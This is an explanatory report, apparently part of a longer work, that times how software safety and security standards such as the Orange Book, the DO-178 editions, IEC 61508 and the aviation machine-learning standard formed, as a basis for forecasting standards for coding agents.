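# How Long Software Safety Standards Took to Form, and What That Implies for Coding-Agent Standards

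## Choosing the dates to measure

Software safety and security standards are published, agreed requirements for software whose failure could injure people or expose secrets. Makers of aircraft, industrial equipment, medical devices and cars build to such standards, and governments have used similar documents when buying computers for classified work. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little human direction, now need standards too. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents could work autonomously for hours and could write and debug code, and it committed to helping industry write standards for them.

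Older fields left a record of how long their safety standards took to form. Anyone using that record to forecast first needs to define a few terms and decide which dates to use, because the choice of dates can change the answer by a factor of four.

### Standards, guidance, law and certificates

The International Trade Centre's *International standards* defines a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here means that a committee of interested parties approves the text under rules that require it to address objections.

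Aviation's DO-178C, published jointly by the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, shows what a software safety standard contains. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard's guidance as objectives for each process in the life of the software, activities that can meet those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence that would show they have been met. The processes run from planning and development through verification to quality assurance and dealings with the certifier. Nearly all of this concerns how people work and what records they keep, while each autopilot's own requirements specify what it should do.

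Software safety standards deal with functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines this in Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013) as the part of overall safety that depends on units operating correctly in response to their inputs. These units include control systems and their software. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the example of a thermal sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before its windings overheat. Heat-resistant insulation guards against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

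In a security evaluation, someone other than the maker examines a product against published security criteria. The Common Criteria, the international criteria for this purpose, cover unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised modification and loss of use. The main difference from safety work, which deals with problems such as a failed sensor or a programmer's mistake, is that a security evaluator has to allow for someone who wants the system to fail. Nibaldi (1979), in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*, assumed that malicious users or their programs may try to reach information they have no right to see. Coding agents raise both safety and security concerns, and NIST's announcement covers the reliability and security of agents.

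The US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* to the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers distinguishes technical regulations, which governments make mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary. A voluntary standard becomes mandatory when a regulator refers to it. European law gives harmonised standards a weaker legal effect. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a maker who follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

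Guidance falls between the two and causes most of the difficulty in choosing a date. The FAA calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with its regulations, and adds that its circular is not mandatory. But an applicant who chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. In Europe, the European Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) requires an applicant who wants another route to show an equivalent level of software safety and get the agency's approval for that product. Few companies with an aircraft to deliver would choose to do that, so such voluntary guidance comes close to a binding rule.

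Certification is a formal statement by an authority or an independent body that a product or process meets a standard. The *Trade Guide* also lists laboratory testing and the supplier's own declaration as ways to show conformity. The meaning of "certification" has changed over time. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), the "Orange Book", reserved the word for a judgement on a whole system in its place of use, and states that a completed product evaluation did not amount to one. The product rating is still the event to date, because it was a government body's statement that a commercial product met a published class of requirements.

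### Why testing the finished product is not enough

Engineers can often establish the safety of a mechanical part by running many copies until some break, because parts wear out at measurable rates. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) separates these random hardware failures from systematic failures, which come from errors in specification, design, construction or use. A systematic failure recurs whenever the circumstances that produce it recur, and every software fault is of this kind. The article also cites an analysis by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 control-system incidents, in which 60% of the failures were "built in" before the system entered use.

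Two NASA researchers worked out what it would cost to treat software like hardware anyway. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is

10 ÷ −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

or about 1.14 million years. Testers who run one copy would expect to wait that long for a single failure, and a single failure is weak statistical evidence. With ten copies the wait falls to about 114,000 years; with ten thousand it is still 114 years.

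Extrapolating from the bugs already found does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The line they fitted implies that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

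Computers have become much faster since. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation had made far more testing feasible, but found that the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that judges each answer right or wrong could be trusted. They concluded that there were still limits to what anyone could credibly claim for a system before it had operated, and that some requirements exceeded them.

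This is why the standards ask for evidence about process as well as test results. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, so the aviation industry agreed on activities meant to find and remove those errors. But Littlewood and Strigini saw little hard evidence that the prescribed practices work, and called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, had not agreed on what following it allows them to claim about a system. A committee drafting such a standard has to agree on good practice without the measurements that would settle disagreements.

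### Assurance levels and tools

Each scheme has assurance levels, which set how much evidence the maker must produce. In aviation, the aircraft's safety assessment assigns the level according to how severe a failure would be, so a flight control needs more evidence than a cabin light. Level A is stricter than level D. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, of which 4 is the strictest. Nibaldi proposed seven levels of protection, numbered 0 to 6, and the Orange Book replaced them with classes running from D up to A1.

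These scales do not convert into one another. Even within aviation, the FAA needs a conversion table for software it approved under older editions of DO-178. Level 2 under the second edition satisfies today's levels B, C and D but not A. The original edition had only the levels "critical", "essential" and "non-essential". A certification date therefore means little without the level, since a product may reach a low level years before anyone attempts a high one.

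Tool qualification provides evidence that engineers can trust a software tool enough to drop some of the checks on its output. RTCA published separate guidance on it, DO-330, on the same day as DO-178C. A coding agent is both a product that someone could evaluate in its own right and a tool whose output goes into other products, so forecasters have to specify which kind of document they mean by "a standard for coding agents."

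### Five milestones

Five events mark the path from a problem to an established scheme. The dates in the last column are those of the Orange Book.

| Milestone | The event that counts | Orange Book |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The accident, study or change in technology that led people to start work | October 1967 (a task force begins) or February 1970 (it reports) |
| Start of formal work | A body with a mandate to produce the standard, or its contractor, begins to write requirements | By October 1979 |
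| First publication | The first finished edition, as opposed to a draft for comment | August 1983 |
| First binding demand | A law, regulator, buyer or contract requires the standard | December 1985 |
| Routine certification | Independent bodies certify products from several makers every year | 1992 to 1994 |

Two intervals follow from them:

drafting time = first publication − start of formal work

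adoption lag = first binding demand − first publication

The Orange Book's adoption lag was two years and four months, from 15 August 1983 to 26 December 1985, when the Department of Defense made the criteria mandatory for its own components. The requirement applied to no one else, and a date of this kind should always be given with a note of who had to comply.

DO-178C gives a shorter figure of 19 months. RTCA dated it 13 December 2011, and the FAA recognised it on 19 July 2013 in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013). Recognition is not a demand, but it assured applicants that the regulator would accept the document, and in aviation it is the closest event to a first binding demand that has an exact date. DO-178C also revised a standard the industry already knew, so its lag is a poor guide to a document that is new to everyone. First publication likewise means the first edition only. The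 Common Criteria are also an international standard, and timing them from the May 2026 publication of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) would measure maintenance, because that is the fifth edition of their first part.

The date when certification became routine is the least precise of the five. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* lists three evaluations completed under the scheme in 1984, no more than four a year through 1991, six in 1992 and 17 in 1994. The date is 1992 if routine means at least five evaluations a year, and 1994 if it means at least ten. Repeat evaluations of the same product also inflate the counts, so a range is better than a single year.

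### How the start date changes the answer

Participants and historians agree on when the Orange Book appeared, but not on how long it took to produce. *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, a personal account by Schafer, who was involved, dates the first public draft to 24 May 1982 and the orange-covered edition to 15 August 1983.

| Counting from | Date | Years to August 1983 |
|---|---|---|
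| Start of the Ware task force on computer security | October 1967 | 15.8 |
| Last meeting of the Anderson panel | September 1972 | 10.9 |
| Nibaldi's proposed criteria | October 1979 | 3.8 |
| First public draft | May 1982 | 1.2 |

The Orange Book took about 16, 11, or 4 years, depending on which dates are used. A careless reader of its history could also get 15 months, and the subtraction would still be correct.

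The argument for starting in 1979 is that nobody was drafting evaluation criteria much before then. The Ware task force studied how to protect classified information on shared computers. The Anderson panel, which the Air Force convened in 1972, laid out a research programme meant to produce specifications the government could use when buying systems. Lipner recounts that the Department of Defense did not turn to the idea of publishing criteria for commercial vendors to meet until the late 1970s. Counting the Orange Book's drafting time from 1972 would therefore include work on a different plan.

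Even 1979 is slightly late as a start date, because Nibaldi's proposal was complete by October of that year. According to the Department of Defense's history, the work began at MITRE, the research organisation where Nibaldi worked, after a workshop in November 1978. On that account, drafting took between 3.8 and 4.8 years.

The longer counts are still useful because they include the time spent developing the ideas behind a standard. The Department of Defense's history of the criteria begins in October 1967, and the Orange Book rests on a concept from the Anderson panel, a mechanism that checks every access to information and is small enough for analysts to examine completely. The drafters in 1979 could move fairly quickly because others had spent a decade on the ideas. The time from trigger to publication is the better guide for a field that still has to develop its ideas, and drafting time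 is the better guide when a committee only has to agree on existing ones. Which case applies to coding agents is a question for the forecast.

The same rule has to apply to old and new cases. NIST's February 2026 announcement, which promised research, guidelines and listening sessions, falls between a trigger and the start of formal work under the definitions above. A forecaster who measures drafting time from that announcement should measure the Orange Book's from a comparable event, such as the launch of the Defense Department's Computer Security Initiative in 1977. That would give the Orange Book a drafting time of about six years.

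### Efforts that failed and efforts still under way

A list of published standards leaves out failed attempts, because standards bodies catalogue what they publish, while a committee that gives up leaves some drafts and minutes that few people look for. Even the Orange Book, one of the better documented cases, has gaps of this kind in its history. Lipner thinks that draft criteria may have existed between 1979 and 1982 but found no sign that they circulated widely. He also describes Project Guardian, an Air Force attempt to rebuild an operating system around a small security core. The project was meant to produce a system rather than a standard, and its funding had collapsed by 1976. Historians remember it largely because its ideas resurfaced in the Orange Book.

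Leaving out failed efforts most distorts estimates of the chance of success. Suppose that ten committees start work, six publish after an average of five years, and four give up. Someone who sees only the six will report that standards take five years, but a better forecast at the outset would have been a 60% chance of publishing a standard at all. A set of famous standards can show how long successful efforts took, but not how likely an effort was to succeed.

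Unfinished efforts also distort the average, but in a different way, because we know only their minimum duration. The ILO Encyclopaedia article describes IEC 61508, under its draft number IEC 1508, as a "proposed" standard with seven parts and no completion date. Anyone timing it then could have recorded only how long it had taken so far, which statisticians call a censored duration.

Leaving out censored cases, meaning efforts that have not yet finished, makes standards look faster to form than they are. If three hypothetical efforts finished in 3, 5 and 7 years and a fourth is still open after 6, the finished ones average 5 years. Counting the fourth as if it ended today raises the average to 5.25, which is still too low because the fourth will take longer than 6 years. A better method includes each open effort for as long as observers have followed it, and estimates, for example, what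 share of the efforts still open after five years finished in the next two. On 5 December 2026 NIST's initiative was a little over nine months old, so it enters the record as at least nine months, with no end date.

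## Timing the aviation case: DO-178 from 1980 to today

Civil aviation has had four editions of DO-178, its standard for airborne software, since 1982. RTCA and EUROCAE produced all four and the FAA recognised each one, so their timelines are easier to compare than those of unrelated standards. The first edition took 20 months to draft, and the fourth took nearly seven years.

| Edition | Work began | Published | Drafting time | FAA recognition | Adoption lag |
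|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | May 1980 | January 1982 | 20 months | 3 September 1982 | About 8 months |
| DO-178A | Early 1983 | March 1985 | About 2 years | 12 August 1986 | 17 months |
| DO-178B | Summer or autumn 1989 | 1 December 1992 | 3.2 to 3.4 years | 11 January 1993 | 6 weeks |
| DO-178C | Early 2005 | 13 December 2011 | Nearly 7 years | 19 July 2013 | 19 months |

Most of the committee dates come from Elliott's *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011). Elliott worked at Boeing and helped draft DO-178C. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) gives the exact publication dates of the last two editions. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives an earlier date for the first edition, 1981, which would make its drafting time slightly shorter.

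### What set off the first edition

RTCA formed Special Committee 145, "Digital Avionics Software", in May 1980 to write down software practices for the computer-based equipment that manufacturers had begun to build for aircraft. The FAA's *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics Document RTCA/DO-178A* (1986) gives much the same reason, that designers were adopting microcomputers and the agency expected them to use many more. Rapita Systems, in a 2026 history of the standard, also points to digital systems replacing analogue gauges and mechanical linkages. No accident seems to have prompted RTCA to form the committee. The accidents that Elliott uses to illustrate dangerous failures happened in 1993, 1996 and 2001, when three editions were already in print.

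The causes given in these accounts are all technological, though someone on the committee may still have had a particular accident in mind. Technologies spread gradually, so there is no single date to count from. The aviation case therefore provides good data on drafting times but no reliable interval from trigger to publication.

The 20 months also leave out some work done in Europe. EUROCAE had already formed Working Group 12, which had a document, ED-35, ready to publish by October 1980. EUROCAE held it back so that the two organisations could write a common text. Five months after it started, the American committee could therefore work with people who had just finished a European equivalent.

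### From DO-178 to DO-178B

The first edition was a set of best practices. It gave manufacturers and certification authorities a common basis for discussion, but it told applicants to meet its intent without setting specific objectives. According to Elliott, users soon agreed that it needed revision. It didn't discuss how software is developed or make clear which documents an authority would want to see.

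RTCA decided early in 1983 to revise DO-178, only a year after publishing it, and Special Committee 152 produced DO-178A by March 1985. The new edition was much stricter about process and documentation. Meanwhile, many companies that had never worked under such requirements were starting to make avionics containing software. Elliott reports that "entire projects failed" because applicants and authorities understood the document's requirements differently, and that authorities in different regions also disagreed.

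The FAA asked RTCA for another revision in early 1989. A preliminary group that included airlines, pilots and business aviation agreed, citing advances in software and conflicting interpretations of DO-178A. RTCA then formed Special Committee 167. Drafting took a little over three years counted from the committee's formation, or nearly four counted from the FAA's request.

More than 200 people served on the committee and its European counterpart, including Finelli and Littlewood, whose arguments about the limits of software testing appear in the previous section. Five joint working groups rewrote the whole document. DO-178B set out objectives for each process, with tables showing which objectives apply to which software. It also put far more weight on testing software against its requirements.

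### Levels A to E

DO-178B introduced the five levels that aviation still uses. The examples below are Elliott's, and the counts of objectives are those of DO-178C.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft may crash | The fuel system fails to transfer fuel and the engines stop | 71 | 30 |
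| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, perhaps with a few deaths | The 1993 accident to Lufthansa flight 2904 | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, perhaps with injuries | Fire-suppression gas enters the cabin when there is no fire | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or some inconvenience | A navigation database becomes unavailable and the crew change route | 26 | 2 |
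| E | None | An emergency beacon fails | 0 | 0 |

An objective might be that all source code traces back to a requirement, so that the software contains only functions someone asked for. Independence means that a tool or someone other than the developer does the check. The number of objectives increases most from level D to level C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independent checks on 12 more objectives and has the strictest coverage requirement.

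Coverage measures how much of the program the tests exercise. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then look for code those tests missed. Suppose a warning should sound when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C the tests have to run every statement, and for this warning a single test with the aircraft low and the wheels up is enough. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires the tests to produce both outcomes of each decision, so the engineers need another test in which the warning stays silent.

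Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage. The engineers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which in this example takes three tests: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up. A decision with ten conditions would need at least 11 tests. The step from B to A is therefore larger than the number of objectives suggests, and its effect on cost depends heavily on how the software is written. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* describes the work for the four highest grades of DO-330, the separate standard for tools, as roughly equivalent to levels A to D.

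### How a circular makes DO-178 the normal route

US regulations set requirements for the aircraft and its equipment and leave the applicant to show that the software meets them. Elliott points out that authorities certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself. The FAA's advisory circular brings DO-178 into this process.

A manufacturer seeking approval writes a plan stating the software's level and how it will meet the objectives. The authority, or an engineer with delegated powers, reviews the plan and later the evidence. A manufacturer that wants to use its own method must first get it approved, which is a strong reason to use DO-178 instead.

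A circular is also much easier to change than a regulation. The FAA's 1986 circular fits on a page. It accepted DO-178A without requiring it, as the current circular does with DO-178C, and cancelled the earlier circular that had recognised the first edition. The FAA also reserved the right to override parts of the committee's document by issuing circulars on specific regulations.

An older edition can remain in use after the FAA recognizes a new one. The current circular, *AC 20-115D*, still explains how companies can use their DO-178B processes for new development. It also has rules for modifying software that the agency approved under any of the three older editions. Recognition of DO-178C in July 2013 therefore began a transition, and some work under older editions continued for years afterwards.

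The adoption lags range from six weeks to 19 months, with no trend. The shortest was for DO-178B, which was a complete rewrite. Drafting time, however, grew with every edition.

### Why DO-178C took nearly seven years

By the late 1990s, companies had many questions about DO-178B. RTCA and EUROCAE formed a committee in 1997 to answer them, but its main product, DO-248B, only clarified the existing text and added no guidance that applicants could use to show compliance (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*). New development methods required more than clarification, and in December 2004 the two organisations approved a joint committee, SC-205/WG-71, to revise the standard.

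The committee's terms of reference had 14 items, and it ended up with seven documents to write or update: DO-178C itself, a standard for ground-based systems, a volume of supporting information, the standard for tools, and three supplements. The supplements covered object-oriented programming, formal methods (mathematical proofs about software), and model-based development, in which engineers design software as models and often generate code from them.

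Members also disagreed about how much of DO-178B they were allowed to change. They were originally instructed to "strive to minimize changes to the existing text". After what Pothon calls "many procedural discussions", the committee replaced this with an instruction to make the changes that current practice required. The committee also wanted to merge the standard for ground systems into DO-178C, but RTCA and EUROCAE refused, partly because some companies feared the effect on projects already under way.

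The committee had planned to begin by writing down the reason for each DO-178B objective, which would have helped members judge proposed changes. It didn't finish in time to settle their debates, which lasted years, and the explanations went into the supporting volume. DO-178C still leaves its safety argument implicit, and NASA researchers later carried out a project for the FAA to set it out.

The best-documented dispute was over object-oriented programming. In this style, programmers define a general class of component and create specialised versions that inherit its behaviour. The rest of the program can use these versions interchangeably. This makes code easier to reuse, but makes it harder to establish which code will run and whether the tests have covered it.

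NASA, BF Goodrich, Boeing and others worked on a handbook on the subject from 2000 to 2005. A subgroup of the new committee expected to correct and expand it. According to Elliott, the plan caused "substantial discord", and after two years the subgroup had made little progress. New people then joined at a meeting in Vienna, and the group abandoned the handbook. Three compiler specialists helped rebuild the guidance around type theory, the study of which values and operations a program may use in a given place.

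Elliott gives an example of the problem they were trying to solve. A general speed controller has a command for adjusting the speed, and after any positive adjustment the speed must be above zero. Another routine relies on this when it divides distance by speed to calculate the time remaining. A programmer then writes an automatic controller that sets its speed with a different command, and makes the old command do nothing. When part of the program still uses the old command, the speed stays at zero, and the time calculation fails because it divides by zero.

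The automatic controller violates a guarantee of the general one, even though each component could work exactly as its author intended. The subgroup got past a dispute about good style by adopting a property it could test, the Liskov substitution principle. This 1987 rule requires that anything provable about a general type also be true of its specialised versions. Engineers can check this, partly by running the general component's tests on each specialised version.

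The committee approved most of the object-oriented supplement in Paris in October 2009 and the rest in Marseille in June 2010. Some members were still challenging it in November 2010. Elliott calls them "revisionists", which is the winning side's term, so his account may favor that side. Aviation took nearly 12 years from the start of work on the handbook to publish agreed guidance on one programming technique, though a list of published standards would show only the last seven of those years.

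The object-oriented supplement can't explain the whole delay, because the committee had approved its core two years before publication. Members had expected to finish everything in Long Beach in November 2010, but the model-based supplement still had problems. They planned two more meetings and cancelled the first. RTCA gave DO-178C, the three supplements and the tool standard the same publication date, so the slowest document could hold up all the others.

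DO-178B's committee also had a very large membership and changed far more of the core text than DO-178C's did, yet it finished in about half the time. DO-178C more likely progressed slowly because experts had not yet agreed on many of the techniques, and because the committee decided to publish everything at once. Four editions are too few to prove this, but the sequence of missed meetings fits it well.

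### The machine-learning standard

RTCA and EUROCAE have not replaced DO-178C in the 15 years since its release, and Rapita Systems reports that no major revision is planned. New work has gone into separate documents. For machine learning, EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, formed a joint committee in 2019, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE.

DO-178C fits machine learning badly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that engineers can't trace a neural network's weights to individual requirements. Coverage is also uninformative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%.

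The committee fell behind early. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a report on the gaps in existing standards as a task for the first six months, but SAE International published that report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), on 30 April 2021, at least 16 months after the committee formed. By December 2023 the members had held 24 plenary meetings and were working on draft 5B of the standard itself, according to SAE Update (2024). SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments.

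The planned publication date has moved repeatedly since then. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for 31 December 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from that August, listed a second ballot in March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In late 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 and supporting information and use cases expected in June 2027. By 5 December 2026 the effort had been under way for at least 6.9 years, about as long as DO-178C took to complete.

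It has taken this long even though the committee narrowed the subject. The first issue covers only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) done before the system enters service, so the model doesn't change in flight. It goes no higher than level C, and it leaves out information security and human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the members haven't yet agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. The committee has postponed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to a second issue.

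*Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023) described the goal as a document that regulators would endorse as an acceptable means of compliance, as they do with DO-178C. That endorsement isn't assured, because the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished system, and EASA has worried that the document will arrive too late for EASA's own rules.

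Neither the FAA nor EASA has waited for a machine-learning standard. The FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which settles how a particular applicant will comply when the usual guidance doesn't fit. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. With DO-178, the standard came first and regulators recognized it up to 19 months later. In machine learning, the European rules could be ready before regulators accept a standard for meeting them, in which case the adoption lag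 may be very short.

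## Timing the industrial, medical and car cases: IEC 61508, IEC 62304 and ISO 26262

Aviation regulators approve every airliner design, and their recognition of DO-178 gave the whole industry a single standard to follow. Refineries, hospitals and car makers had no comparable shared authority, and their software standards came later. IEC 61508, for general industry, appeared from 1998, IEC 62304 for medical devices in 2006, and ISO 26262 for cars in 2011. All three fields also had well-known accidents involving computers, so comparing the dates can show whether accidents start work on standards or speed it up. The accidents had less effect on this work than their fame suggests.

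### Britain's regulator and the computers in refineries

In 1981 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published a booklet called *Microprocessors in Industry*. Brazendale, who worked at the HSE, wrote in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (1995) that the booklet set out how traditional approaches to industrial safety would have to change. Refineries had used computers for many years, but engineers doubted the computers' reliability and left protection to relief valves, vents and electrical relays. Computers were still attractive for protection because they could test critical components far more often than a person could and give operators better information about the plant.

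Early users often did this badly. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists poorly planned projects, inadequate safety requirements, and documents that described the plant as people imagined it rather than as built. The HSE followed its booklet with full guidelines in 1987, while German and American bodies worked on their own documents.

Accounts differ on whether accidents prompted this work. The 61508 Association's *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* (2024) calls incidents with computer control systems, some as early as the 1960s, the catalyst for the standards. In *Safety critical systems* (2017), Bell, who chaired one of the groups that wrote IEC 61508, begins instead with concerns about the adoption of programmable electronics. Brazendale, writing while the committee was still at work, also starts from the technology. The Association identifies no particular incident from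 before 2005, so the case that an accident triggered the work is weak.

Incidents did influence what went into the standard. The HSE's analysis of 34 control-system incidents, published about ten years after the IEC began its work, identified inadequate specifications as the most common root cause. Brazendale warned that the sample was too small to be statistically significant, but added that studies of software had found much the same.

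*Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) describes one of these incidents. A computer controlling a chemical reactor had instructions to leave every setting unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. It was also supposed to increase the flow of cooling water just after a catalyst went into the reactor. When a fault occurred right after the catalyst went in, the computer left the water at its old setting, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through the relief valve.

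The program had followed its specification exactly, so it would have passed a test against that specification. The plant's designers had also carried out a hazard analysis. This is why IEC 61508 covers a system from first concept to disposal, and sets requirements for managers and staff competence as well as for equipment.

### Thirteen years to the first parts

The IEC set up a task group in September 1985 to consider whether a general standard for programmable safety systems was feasible. Two working groups, one for software and one for whole systems, had written a seven-part draft, numbered IEC 1508, by 1995. Wilson and Black reported in 1997 that parts 1, 3, 4 and 5 were a stage ahead of the rest. The IEC published those four parts in 1998 and the other three in 2000. Part 3 covers software and part 2 covers hardware, so users had the final software requirements more than a year before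 the final hardware requirements.

The first parts therefore took about 13 years to draft, and the complete set nearly 15. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the 1985 group was only studying feasibility. Brazendale traces the project to the response to the HSE's 1987 guidelines, which gives 11 years to the first parts. Accounts also differ on the publication date. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) gives 1997, the book chapter *IEC/EN 61508* gives 1999, and IEC (2010) puts the first edition in 1998.

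Wilson and Black, who worked for the HSE and BP, say that most of the difficulties were not technical. Countries had different laws on risk, industries had different habits and different relations with their regulators, and plant owners feared that they would have to rebuild their facilities. Some countries argued that safety management was outside the group's remit. The drafters kept the safety management requirements but reworded several paragraphs and changed the title to "management of functional safety". Elsewhere they put alternative methods into an annex and let each country or industry choose.

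### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliably a safety function must work. Many safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, act only when something goes wrong. For these, the SIL sets a range for the probability that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 times |
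| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Fails between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Fails between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 times |

Suppose that the ordinary controls on a fuel tank fail once every ten years, and that the tank then overflows and catches fire unless a separate shutdown system closes the inlet valve. The owner has decided, within the law, that one such fire in 5,000 years is tolerable. The shutdown system may then fail with a probability of at most

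(1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 0.002,

or twice in a thousand demands, which falls in SIL 2. If the owner adds an independent mechanical overflow that works nine times out of ten, the shutdown system may fail ten times as often, with a probability of 0.02, and SIL 1 is enough.

The ten years in this example comes from a rule in the draft. Brazendale explains that nobody could claim an ordinary control system caused trouble less than once in ten years unless they had also qualified that system under the standard. IEC 61508 leaves the owner and the regulator to set the tolerable risk, because countries differ in their laws and in how much risk they accept.

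Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets such a target. If a valve sticks unnoticed once every 250 years on average, and staff test it once a year, a hidden fault lasts for about six months. The valve is then out of action for 0.5 ÷ 250 = 0.002 of the time, which just meets the tank's target. Software has no comparable failure rate, so the standard instead recommends development techniques for each level, which become more demanding at higher levels. A claim that a program is "SIL 3" therefore means that its makers used the methods listed for SIL 3, not that anyone has measured it failing less than once in a thousand demands. Littlewood and Strigini complained about this gap.

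### Why a general standard was meant to produce others

Refineries, trains and machine tools have the same kinds of electronics and the same kinds of mistakes. A general standard lets committees in each industry start from one set of ideas instead of inventing their own. IEC lists helping these committees as one of IEC 61508's major objectives, and also intended the standard for industries that had none of their own. Ladkin says that a sector's own standard takes precedence over IEC 61508.

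The process industries, which include refineries and chemical plants, began first. By 1995 thirteen countries had agreed to work on a process-industry version of IEC 61508, with instructions to conform to that standard while it was still a draft. Their version, IEC 61511, appeared in 2003, at least eight years after the group started and about five years after the first parts of IEC 61508. A machinery standard, IEC 62061, followed in 2005. The European railways also had their own standards.

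The 61508 Association says that sector standards use terms engineers in each industry recognise, whereas in the early years process and mechanical engineers left the general standard to the instrument specialists. But speakers at a 2017 safety seminar, reported by EEJournal, questioned whether every industry needed to spend years on a document that might differ from the others only in detail.

Nobody can give an exact date for the first binding demand to follow IEC 61508. Ladkin wrote in 2008 that the standard had been "slowly making its way" into the mainstream for a decade. By then the HSE was using it to judge whether a company had reduced risk as far as was reasonably practicable, which English law requires. That makes the standard hard for a British plant owner to ignore, although no statute requires it.

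Brazendale reports that in 1995 TÜV, the German testing organisation, was already certifying safety controllers against a German standard that was still a draft. The hardware part of IEC 1508 used similar concepts. The five milestones can therefore occur out of order, and a forecaster who waits for a standard to be published before looking for certificates could miss the first ones.

### The second and third editions

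Bell (2005) wrote in *Introduction to IEC 61508* that the IEC was already revising the standard. That year, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and a failed overfill switch at the Buncefield fuel depot in England led to an explosion and a four-day fire. Bell, who led the revision, said in *How functional safety helps to save lives* (Erdmann, 2008) that the team was basing its changes mainly on the comments it had received, and was weighing safety improvements against the effect on existing users. He expected the work to finish by early 2010, and the second edition came out on 30 April that year.

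The speakers in EEJournal's report argued that committees often update standards only after something has exposed a failing in them. This revision doesn't fit that pattern well. It had begun for other reasons, and Bell said it was based mainly on users' comments, though some of those comments may well have come from people thinking about Buncefield.

The third edition of IEC 61508 has taken much longer. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) told colleagues that the IEC had released a draft for comment at the start of October 2022, and predicted that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy". The next draft went to a vote between February and May 2025 (IEC, 2025). The final vote on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026.

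The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The page is out of date, since it still describes the 2025 draft as "due in early 2026", but its forecast now looks reasonable, or perhaps slightly late. IEC (2026) still listed the edition as in development after the November vote.

The new part 1 clarifies that artificial intelligence fits into the scope as a class of software technology, and refers readers elsewhere for guidance. It limits its security requirements to the analysis of hazards and risks. Sixteen years after the second edition, the IEC has left much of the detail on AI and security to other documents, much as RTCA did with machine learning.

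### The Therac-25 overdoses

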